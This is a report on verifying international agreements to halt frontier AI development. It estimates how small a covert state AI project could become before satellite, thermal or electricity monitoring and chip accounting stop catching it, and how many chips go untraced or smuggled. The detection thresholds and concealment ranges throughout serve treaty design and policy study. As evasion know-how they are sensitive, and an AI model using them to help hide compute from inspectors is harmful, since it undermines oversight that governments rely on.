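# When the Compute Needed for Covert AI Research Falls Below What Detection Can Catch

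## What does it mean for covert AI research to fall below detection?

Covert AI research falls below detection when a project big enough to defeat the purpose of an international agreement on AI has become small enough for the other parties to overlook. Several groups of researchers have proposed agreements that would halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Governments that distrust each other would want proof that the others were complying, and most proposals for getting it rely on the fact that AI research runs on specialised computer chips, which occupy buildings, draw electricity and give off heat. The larger a secret project is, the more of these traces it leaves. But the number of chips needed for a given piece of AI work has been falling for years, so a secret project can do the same work while leaving fewer traces.

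### What the parties would have to check

One detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that argues for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban is there because better methods could otherwise let developers get steadily more capable systems out of runs of the permitted size.

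*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "verification" to mean processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. This is a weaker standard than proof. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research organisation RAND, inspectors must confirm that a party's declared computing matches its description and follows the rules. They must also confirm that nobody is doing undeclared large-scale computing, whether on spare chips inside a known data centre or in a data centre they don't know about.

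Hidden data centres are the hard case for detection, and states are the most likely to build them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of violator: a covert state project with strong security and perhaps its own secret data centres, an established AI company, and academics or other researchers with few resources. Inspectors already know where to find the companies, and Scher expects poorly funded researchers to progress slowly, if at all, without a new approach to AI. Below, "covert project" means an AI research effort that one party to an agreement hides from the others.

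### Why verification centres on compute

AI progress depends on data, algorithms and compute (the computation used for AI work). Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy and carry, but compute needs hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names four properties that make compute easier to govern. It is detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips in a data center that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because a government can block access to chips in a way that it cannot block access to ideas. Inspectors can count it, and only a handful of firms can make the chips.

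The last property may matter most for an agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. (Independent scientists wrote the brief, and it does not state the UN's position.) *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use and that one, ASML, makes the lithography machines for printing them. Having so few producers makes chip accounting conceivable, in which inspectors compare the chips that factories have produced with the chips whose owner and location they know.

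Inspectors could monitor things other than chips, though less effectively. Baker and colleagues point out that electricity has too many ordinary uses and that stored algorithms take up hardly any space. People are a better candidate, since Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier research. They would use interviews and whistleblower programmes alongside chip controls. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because a covert site may be hard to find and partly because several scattered sites may work together as one.

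### FLOP, H100-equivalents and megawatts

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation of the kind AI chips perform. Total FLOP measures the work in a training run, while FLOP per second measures hardware speed.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation builds its public database of AI data centres, gives the formula. The number of H100-equivalents is the hardware's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in training, divided by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the speed of one H100. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents, however much power it draws.

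This report uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of roughly 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. That is somewhat low for a whole facility. Epoch AI multiplies the power of the servers by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment, then by 1.2 to 1.4 to cover cooling and electrical losses. If the servers alone take one kilowatt per chip, a facility with 10,000 chips needs between 14 and 16 MW, which is why some estimates are closer to 15 MW. The conversion also applies only to chips of the H100's generation. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a 10 MW building holds more H100-equivalents as its owner replaces the hardware.

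The table below shows what these quantities amount to. Its last column gives the time needed for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Sastry and colleagues use for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The times are simple calculations that assume the chips run at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Time for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 11 years |
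| 1,000 | 1 MW | 2 × 10¹⁸ | about 13 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2 × 10¹⁹ | about 39 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2 × 10²⁰ | about 4 days |

A major state could easily afford a site in the middle of this range. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of large AI data centres at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that rate, a 10 MW site would cost about $300 million, a small fraction of a major state's defence budget.

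### What AI research spends compute on

A research project uses compute to train models, run experiments and run AI systems that do research. One building can host all three. Epoch AI notes that owners may use an AI data centre to experiment on, train and deploy models.

Training a frontier model is the most conspicuous use of compute. Baker and colleagues define large-scale development as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, a threshold they chose to roughly match what near-frontier projects use.

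Experiments vary enormously in size. Scher cites an investigation by Peter Barnett into the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which found that about half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight such chips draw about as much power as three electric kettles, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that do well in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers who want to know which will work at the frontier have to run larger tests, which are easier to detect. Nobody has publicly established how much compute limits frontier research overall.

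Running AI systems as researchers also takes compute. AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers, and Scher expects that by the time an agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Software is very easy to copy and harder to notice than a staff of scientists, but inspectors could monitor AI systems far more closely than the law would let them monitor people. A covert project that replaced scientists with software would have fewer people who might talk but, other things being equal, more chips to hide, so an estimate that counts only the final training run will understate the compute it needs.

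### Required compute, detection limit and crossing date

Required compute is the least compute with which a covert project could reach a stated AI capability in a stated time. It depends on the time allowed as well as the capability. As the table shows, a project that can take 13 months over a training run needs only a tenth of the chips that would finish it in 39 days. A method's detection limit is the facility size below which inspectors using that method no longer find facilities reliably. The crossing date is the date when required compute falls below the detection limit.

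With several methods in use, there are several limits. Write R(t) for required compute at date t, and L₁(t), L₂(t) and so on for the limits of the different methods, all in H100-equivalents. A covert project has to escape every method at once, so it goes unfound only if

R(t) < min(L₁(t), L₂(t), …),

and the crossing date is the first date at which this holds. The method with the lowest limit is the one that binds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors can reliably find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents from satellite images and one of 5,000 from electricity records. A project that needs 8,000 would not show up in the images, but the electricity records would give it away. Better satellites would change nothing here unless they brought the imaging limit below 5,000.

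The formula treats each limit as a sharp threshold, but real detection is probabilistic. If two independent methods each have a 50% chance of exposing a site, the site escapes both only a quarter of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten make this point about images and power records, noting that a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of electricity, or the reverse. Combining methods can therefore detect sites somewhat below the limit of the best single method. The gain is smaller when the same property hides a site from both methods, as small size does.

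Baker and colleagues state a seemingly opposite rule, that a verification regime is only as strong as its weakest part. Their rule applies to an earlier choice. A government that means to cheat can misreport its declared computing, divert chips inside a known data centre or build a hidden one, and it will pick the route with the least risk of exposure. Once it chooses a hidden facility, it faces every method that can detect hidden facilities. The detection limit matters so much because even excellent inspection of declared data centres gives little protection if an undeclared one with enough computing power can go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues also caution that several small violations on different routes might add up to a large one.

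Discussions of covert AI research easily conflate three claims: that a facility is too small to see, that its chips are too few for anyone to notice they are missing, and that the project is too weak to matter.

Whether a facility is too small to see and whether missing chips are too few to notice are separate questions. A large stock of chips spread over many sites could go unseen at every site and still leave a large gap in the world's chip accounts. Finding that gap may not help inspectors find a building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that records can often trace chips to an owner without revealing where the chips are, so inspectors might know that thousands had vanished but not know where to look.

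Whether a covert project is strong enough to matter depends on how much compute its work requires, which neither satellites nor chip ledgers can measure. No proposed method could detect eight chips in a basement, but they threaten an agreement only if they are enough to do something it was meant to prevent. Verification fails, in the sense used here, only when a project can do such a thing at a site too small to see and with too few chips for anyone to notice them missing from the ledgers.

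### An early warning about falling compute needs

Sastry and colleagues, who made the most thorough early case for governing AI through compute, listed this possibility among the weaknesses of their own proposal in February 2024. They wrote that compute governance works better when a capability takes a great deal of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They saw long-run trends slowly weakening each condition. Algorithmic progress cuts the number of operations a capability needs, a dollar buys more operations every year, and methods that reduce the traffic between chips could let developers split one training run among several smaller sites. They said it was unclear whether these trends would continue in the long run and what their limits were, if any.

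They also argued that although the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls, the compute needed to reach the frontier has kept rising, so the most capable models would still come from a few actors whom governments can regulate. This is reassuring if the frontier keeps moving, but much less so under a halt. If the parties openly stop at some level, the relevant measure is the compute needed to go a stated distance beyond it. That target is fixed, so the compute needed to reach it falls over time. A research ban might slow the fall but could not undo the progress made before the ban began.

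Baker and colleagues think it is probably unworkable to prevent violations indefinitely at a fixed amount of compute or a fixed level of capability. They see verification as a way to gain time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production and perhaps large algorithmic experiments, though this would have drawbacks.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden facilities would be the first part of an agreement to fail. Inspectors can still check each chip in monitored data centres however little compute a violation takes, and new chips will come from a few known factories for some years yet. But a hidden site gets harder to tell from an ordinary building as it shrinks. They say this difficulty begins at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, and acknowledge that the figure is based on a single analysis.

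## How small a facility can satellites and power monitoring find?

The 10 MW figure from Koopmanschap and Barten is the best public estimate of the smallest facility that satellites can reliably find, but it assumes nobody has tried to hide the facility. They support the estimate with data on how buildings of different sizes get rid of heat and one small test of an image-recognition program.

### The three tasks of enforcement

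Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. Inspectors therefore have to prevent violations inside the data centres they monitor, make sure that newly made chips go only to those data centres, and find the existing chips that nobody has declared. For each of these tasks, Koopmanschap and Barten look for the breaking point, the amount of compute below which the available policies stop working.

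The first two tasks remain possible at any scale because each has a fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is computing, they can have its power cut. If they can't keep track of new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. Both tasks get harder as violations need less compute, because more people could commit one and a small theft of chips matters more. In the long run a country might build a secret chip factory, though Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

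Inspectors searching for undeclared chips can't fall back on a shutdown, because they can't switch off a building they don't know about. But if chip tracking works, no new chips can reach a hidden site after the agreement starts, so inspectors only have to find chips that already existed. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight published proposals by task and found that the proposals focus more on monitored data centres than on the other two tasks.

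The analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards. It also considers only what is technically possible, although a government might refuse inspectors access long before the technical limits matter.

### Cooling equipment

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a facility that draws 10 MW has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat. Most of the cooling equipment stands outdoors or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it. The kind of equipment depends on the amount of heat.

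A facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 MW by the conversion used here. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the figure nearer 150 MW by including servers and networking. Sites of this class often cover tens or hundreds of football fields, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation. Besides the large, flat-roofed main halls, analysts can usually pick out an electrical substation, long rows of backup generators and banks of cooling fans. A warehouse may have as big a roof, but it has loading bays and trucks around its edges instead of power and cooling equipment.

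At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the facility needs either an array of cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, or a large plant of water-cooled chillers. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building itself can be only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the combination of large cooling equipment and a small building reveals the facility, because cooling towers normally go with much bigger buildings. In a US government survey of commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest.

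A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents no longer has cooling towers. Manufacturers' designs for 1 MW facilities use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with fans that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad. One chiller can remove a few hundred tons of heat (a ton is the cooling industry's unit), and 1 MW is about 284 tons, so one or two chillers may be enough. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same equipment. Central chillers of all kinds serve 3% of US commercial buildings, but these buildings tend to be large and make up 19% of the floor space.

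A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and needs two to six small cooling units. The outdoor parts of these units look like those of any commercial air conditioner of the same capacity. Packaged units of this kind serve 43% of US commercial buildings and 58% of the floor space. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a facility this small has no distinctive external features.

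The survey figures support the argument only indirectly. Cooling towers are on 3% of smaller buildings and central chillers are on 3% of all buildings, so rarity alone does not explain why a 10 MW site should stand out and a 1 MW site should not. Even at 3%, 30,000 of every million smaller buildings would have a cooling tower. The 10 MW site is unusual because it has an array of large towers beside a small building. This is a plausible way to recognise one, but an ordinary building such as a small factory might also have such an array, and the survey does not count how many do.

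Photographs from aircraft or drones show more detail than satellite images, down to a few centimetres, and can show a building from the side. They still show only the outside, so inspectors can't tell what an ordinary-looking chiller is cooling. Inspectors also need permission to fly over another country, but not to photograph it by satellite.

### Electricity use

Inspectors with access to a utility's records could also search for data centres by their electricity use. A busy data centre runs day and night, so its demand is high and nearly constant, whereas demand in most commercial buildings rises in the morning and falls in the evening. However, many other customers also have high, flat demand. The table below gives Koopmanschap and Barten's comparisons, with data-centre counts from a 2023 industry study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

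| Facility | Steady load | Data centres worldwide above this load | Other sites with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | No direct estimate; somewhere between the counts above and below | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
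| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Medium-sized businesses with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock operations |

Pilz and Heim gave a 70% confidence interval of 335 to 1,325 and warned that the true number is probably higher, because company-owned and Chinese facilities are missing from their count. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to tell apart from AI data centres, since they are also buildings full of chips that run constantly. US officials have identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, several times the capacity of the AI facility that inspectors would be looking for.

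A 10 MW load therefore does not identify an AI facility, but inspectors could work through a list of all such loads. Even with the mines and factories included, one country would probably have hundreds or low thousands of candidates, and inspectors could rule out most of them from public information. At 100 kW the list becomes unmanageable. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the United States alone has millions of comparable customers. That figure may be too high, because the federal table they cite counts buildings by size, not electricity use, but inspectors could not visit even a tenth that many.

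A more basic weakness of power monitoring as a check on governments is that it needs the utility's cooperation. A government running a covert project would have strong reason to withhold or alter the records. So inspectors can't count on electricity records to find smaller facilities than satellites can, though the records can help confirm or dismiss a suspicion.

### The evidence for the 10 MW figure

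Some direct evidence also supports the 10 MW figure. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published Data Center Classifier, a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four facilities below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A note in the data describes the smallest as a small university cluster.

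A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The four misses are therefore good evidence that the program does badly on small facilities, but they are too few to tell whether it would find none of them or a third. The sample also contained no facilities between 3.2 MW and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be 4 MW or 9 MW.

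Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many facilities the perfect score above 10 MW covers, which makes it hard to interpret. If there were 20, for instance, a program that misses one large facility in ten would have about a 12% chance of recognising them all. A party to an agreement would want a much lower miss rate than that before relying on the program to find a rival's only secret site.

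Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report how often the program mistakes an ordinary building for a data centre, which could matter more than the misses in a real search. If it made that mistake with 1% of ordinary buildings, a search of a million of them would raise 10,000 false alarms, at least seven times the number of data centres above 10 MW that Pilz and Heim estimated for the whole world. Analysts would have to check each one by hand, so even a program that recognised every large data centre in a test could be of little use for finding an unknown one.

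Koopmanschap and Barten say that a single study is enough to show that detection at 10 MW is possible, but that it doesn't establish the smallest facility anyone could detect. Detection may also work below 10 MW, since more effort might reveal smaller facilities and intelligence agencies may have methods that public research does not reflect.

Whether finding 10 MW facilities is enough depends on what an agreement prohibits. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap the speed of a computing cluster. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 5,000 H100-equivalents at the 8-bit speed used here), and Anthony Aguirre would ban those faster than 10²⁰ (about 50,000). Satellites that reliably find clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore support Aguirre's cap, but under Miotti's they could miss banned clusters of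 5,000 to 10,000. The same two proposals would require licenses for clusters above roughly 50 and 500 H100-equivalents, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters above 16 H100s. Satellite searches could not enforce any of these lower limits on people who chose not to declare their chips.

### Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres

Analysts for Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers catalogue get most of their leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. They rarely begin with satellite images, but use them to find the exact building once they have a lead. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings there that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

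Epoch AI's analysts distinguish a data centre from a factory or warehouse by looking for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation together. They also search for building permits and for the air-quality permits that companies need for diesel generators. The air-quality permits often list how much power the generators supply. Finally, to estimate the facility's size, the analysts count and measure its cooling units and fans, then use data on hundreds of commercial products to work out how much heat the equipment can remove.

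The estimate can be very accurate. For one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from the fans, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But Epoch AI warns that actual capacity could be as much as double or as little as half the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Where the analysts had another figure to compare, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. Errors can be larger if they misidentify the equipment. They once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

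These errors are in estimates of the size of buildings that have already been found, so they matter less for detecting a site than for deciding whether it breaks a limit. An inspector who suspects that a building holds 10 MW of chips, but knows that the true figure might be 5 or 20 MW, can ask to go inside.

Epoch AI estimates that the catalogue covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity as of November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten, using an earlier version, estimated that it covered 15% of the world's AI chips. Neither percentage is a detection rate, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly in the United States, that began operating in 2024 or later, and it never looked for many of the missing data centres. The sites it did find belong mainly to companies that announced them, applied for permits and had no reason to hide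 them.

The catalogue also deals mostly with sites much larger than 10 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, updated in September 2026, lists about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW for the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI says that many data centres below 100 MW are probably missing and that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. That 100 MW threshold is ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite detection begins to fail. The figures are compatible because Epoch AI's reflects what a small research team has catalogued so far, while Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate concerns what a program can recognise when given the right image. The smallest site a government could find would be somewhere between the two, depending on how much effort it made.

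The 10 MW estimate depends on visible cooling equipment, which some large facilities lack. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans on the outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Nothing Amazon has published suggests the buildings are secret, and Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

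### Searching a whole country

FAS considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Up-to-date images are harder for the public to obtain than old ones, and a finished data centre changes little from month to month. FAS limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centres and lack clear visual signs. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) likewise uses images to confirm sites already listed in commercial records. According to the paper, some images are out of date and the newest facilities may not appear at all.

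Construction is much easier to see. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna is building a 100 MW data centre, FAS followed the work from the first cleared ground to the roof. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structure was complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that builders had not finished the foundations. A project of that size gives inspectors more than a year to notice it. Construction is harder to see when the building is smaller. For part of this work, FAS used free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres, so the 100,000-square-metre Ajman site fills about 1,000 pixels, while a 2,000-square-metre building fills about 20.

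Sharper images cost more, but a large state could afford them. FAS quotes commercial prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China and the United States each cover a little under 10 million square kilometres, so imaging either one completely would cost about $150 million at the lowest price and a few billion dollars at the higher ones. Governments also have their own satellites. Recognising the right building among millions is harder, and Clymer's program was an attempt to automate that step.

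### Thermal imaging

Satellites that measure heat could help with this, because they can show signs of activity inside a building as well as what it looks like. A data centre gives off heat at night and at weekends, when most offices do not. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could look for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range throughout the day.

Until recently, the available images were too coarse for this. Teague and colleagues note that Landsat 8, a US government satellite, has a thermal resolution of 100 metres. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-metre building would fill only a fifth of one pixel, and its heat would blend with that of its surroundings. HotSat-1, the first satellite from the British company SatVu, worked from June to December 2023 and recorded heat by day and night at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, according to ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity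 for HotSat-1*. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that its successor, HotSat-2, has the same resolution and began commercial service on 29 June 2026. At 3.5 metres, the same building covers about 160 pixels, enough to separate the cooling equipment from the rest of the roof. A 12-metre container would be three or four pixels long.

So far SatVu has demonstrated this on sites that were already known. Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) describes an image of a bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest data centres in the country. The image shows the heat from the site's cooling systems and substations. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* offers to tell investors when a data centre they have paid for starts running. Inspectors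 could also use such images to check whether a site that a government had declared closed was really idle.

It is less clear that thermal images would lower the detection limit. They might help where a building has unusual cooling equipment that analysts can't identify from its shape. But many ordinary sites that draw steady power also give off steady heat, so a cold store or a telephone exchange could look much like a small data centre. To test this, analysts would have to search a large area for data centres of known size, then count both the ones they missed and the buildings they wrongly flagged. Neither SatVu's image of Rockdale nor its offer to investors is such a test. Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared images to work best alongside inspections of suspect sites, which would let inspectors settle doubtful cases.

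### The effect of deliberate concealment

All the evidence so far comes from facilities whose owners were not trying to hide them. If owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide, but that inspectors still could not be fully confident there was none. They say the subject is under-investigated and the uncertainty is large. Their range is a judgement, and they report no experiment in which one team hid a facility and another looked for it.

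This range matters more than the 10 MW figure to a government deciding whether to trust an agreement, because a covert project might escape satellites at up to ten times the size the published test suggests. Intelligence agencies could narrow the range with better sensors, or with informants and other sources that don't depend on a building's appearance, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

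Teague and colleagues think underwater data centres are a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement. If a project split its hardware among many sites, the detection limit would apply to each site separately and would not cap the total. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest a rough cap on the largest hidden cluster, based on the number of chips that nobody has traced to an owner rather than on satellite images.

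## How many chips can go missing from the accounts?

Chip accounting limits the total compute a government could hide, however many buildings it uses. Koopmanschap and Barten put the current limit at roughly a million chips, enough to fill a hundred sites of the size at which satellites begin to miss them.

### How the accounts work

If factories have made P chips and inspectors know who owns K of them, nobody can be hiding more than P − K.

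Counting chip production is feasible because so few firms are involved. TSMC makes the chips and also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten say no other firm can do this packaging at a comparable scale or yield. Under the system they consider technically sufficient, inspectors would follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre.

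Inspectors could also check the count against the supply of parts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. If memory firms had delivered much more memory than the declared chips contain, inspectors would have reason to suspect undeclared chips.

Chips made in China are harder for other countries to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That is a small part of world production, but it could still matter to inspectors looking for a discrepancy of a few per cent.

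### The case for tracking chips rather than buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings because secret sites are hard to find and several could be linked together. They add that chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate and come from a narrow supply chain. They would monitor data centres too, but expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

Their method is to locate each chip once and then keep it under observation. Inspectors could do this by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. They could start immediately, but only if governments let them in.

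The alternative is to check each chip's location remotely. Servers at known places around the world would send the chip messages and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A secret key on the chip would prove its identity. This method needs no visits and may reveal only a chip's general location, which governments might find easier to accept. But it requires new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one, and anyone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

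Both methods work best for chips that factories haven't made yet. For chips already in use, inspectors would start from lists supplied by governments, and a government planning to cheat would leave some chips off its list. Inspectors can use the accounts to check these lists.

### The public accounts for the end of 2025

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI's database of chip owners:

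| Owner | Quantity (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese customers, not broken down by company | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% (rounded) |

These quantities are labeled chips, but the unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's announcement of the database credits Google with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The difference matters to anyone searching for physical chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's older A100 as less than a third of one. A million H100-equivalents could therefore be about 430,000 TPUv7s or more than 3 million A100s.

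The last two groups of owners together hold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, but most of that is probably not hidden. The "other" owners include dozens of small cloud companies, businesses with their own AI hardware and national laboratories. To keep its charts simple, Epoch AI also puts some owners it can identify in this group, such as Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. This figure is their judgement, not a calculation, so the true number could be several times larger or smaller.

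The cap also assumes that known owners are not helping to hide anything. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A covert American project could use chips from one of them without adding to the unexplained remainder. China would have to inspect those companies' chips to detect this. The United States would have the same difficulty with the 1.12 million H100-equivalents in the Chinese row, and it would also not know which companies to inspect.

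### Errors as large as the gap

Epoch AI estimates chip numbers rather than counting chips at the factory. For Nvidia, it divides the company's revenue among its chip models and uses estimated prices to work out how many of each the company sold. The estimates cover five chip designers, starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others.

Errors in these estimates can be as large as the number of chips that might be missing. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "other" group (*Changelog*, 2026). This had inflated that group and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten's whole estimate of unaccounted-for chips. The uncertainty about Google's own chips is larger still, with estimates ranging from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

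Small judgements about who bought what can also change the estimates by many chips. Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025 from about 11% to 13% because the company's capital spending suggested that the lower figure was out of date. Going by Epoch AI's figures for Oracle, each percentage point represents about 67,000 H100-equivalents over the first three quarters of that year, so the adjustment reassigned more than 130,000. Even for CoreWeave, a cloud company that has published its chip numbers, the 90% confidence interval runs from 811,000 to 866,000, a width of 55,000.

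Governments could do much better than this with factory records and serial numbers, but they would still have to account for delays between sale and use. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Inspectors who compared sales with working chips would have found 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents missing because of these delays. To find diverted chips among them, inspectors would need to track chips through server factories, ships and warehouses as well as data centres.

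### A known owner is not a known location

In the figures Koopmanschap and Barten used, at least 12.7 million H100-equivalents had a known owner but no known building, because Epoch AI had traced far more compute to companies than to particular data centres.

Epoch AI has since located much more, but its ownership figures still don't show which country the chips are in, and American companies often build data centres abroad. The owner of a chip may also not be its user. If a laboratory rents chips from a cloud company, the database attributes them to the cloud company. Chinese companies can legally rent advanced chips abroad this way, subject to some restrictions. An inspector who wants to know what a chip is doing therefore needs to know its owner, location and user.

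Customs records help show which country chips are in. According to an analysis of these records summarised in *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The records cover chips that cross a border openly, but they don't show where a chip goes afterwards.

### Smuggling as a test of the accounts

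Chip smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips can escape control in practice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's total compute.

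Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it collected indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 about diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of these. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

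Epoch AI then reduced the figures to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and increased them to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that reporters and authorities had detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggled compute, with a median of 25%. The result depends heavily on this assumption. Without the other adjustments, 282,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% had been detected and 2.8 million if 10% had. With all the adjustments, this method gave a median of 530,000.

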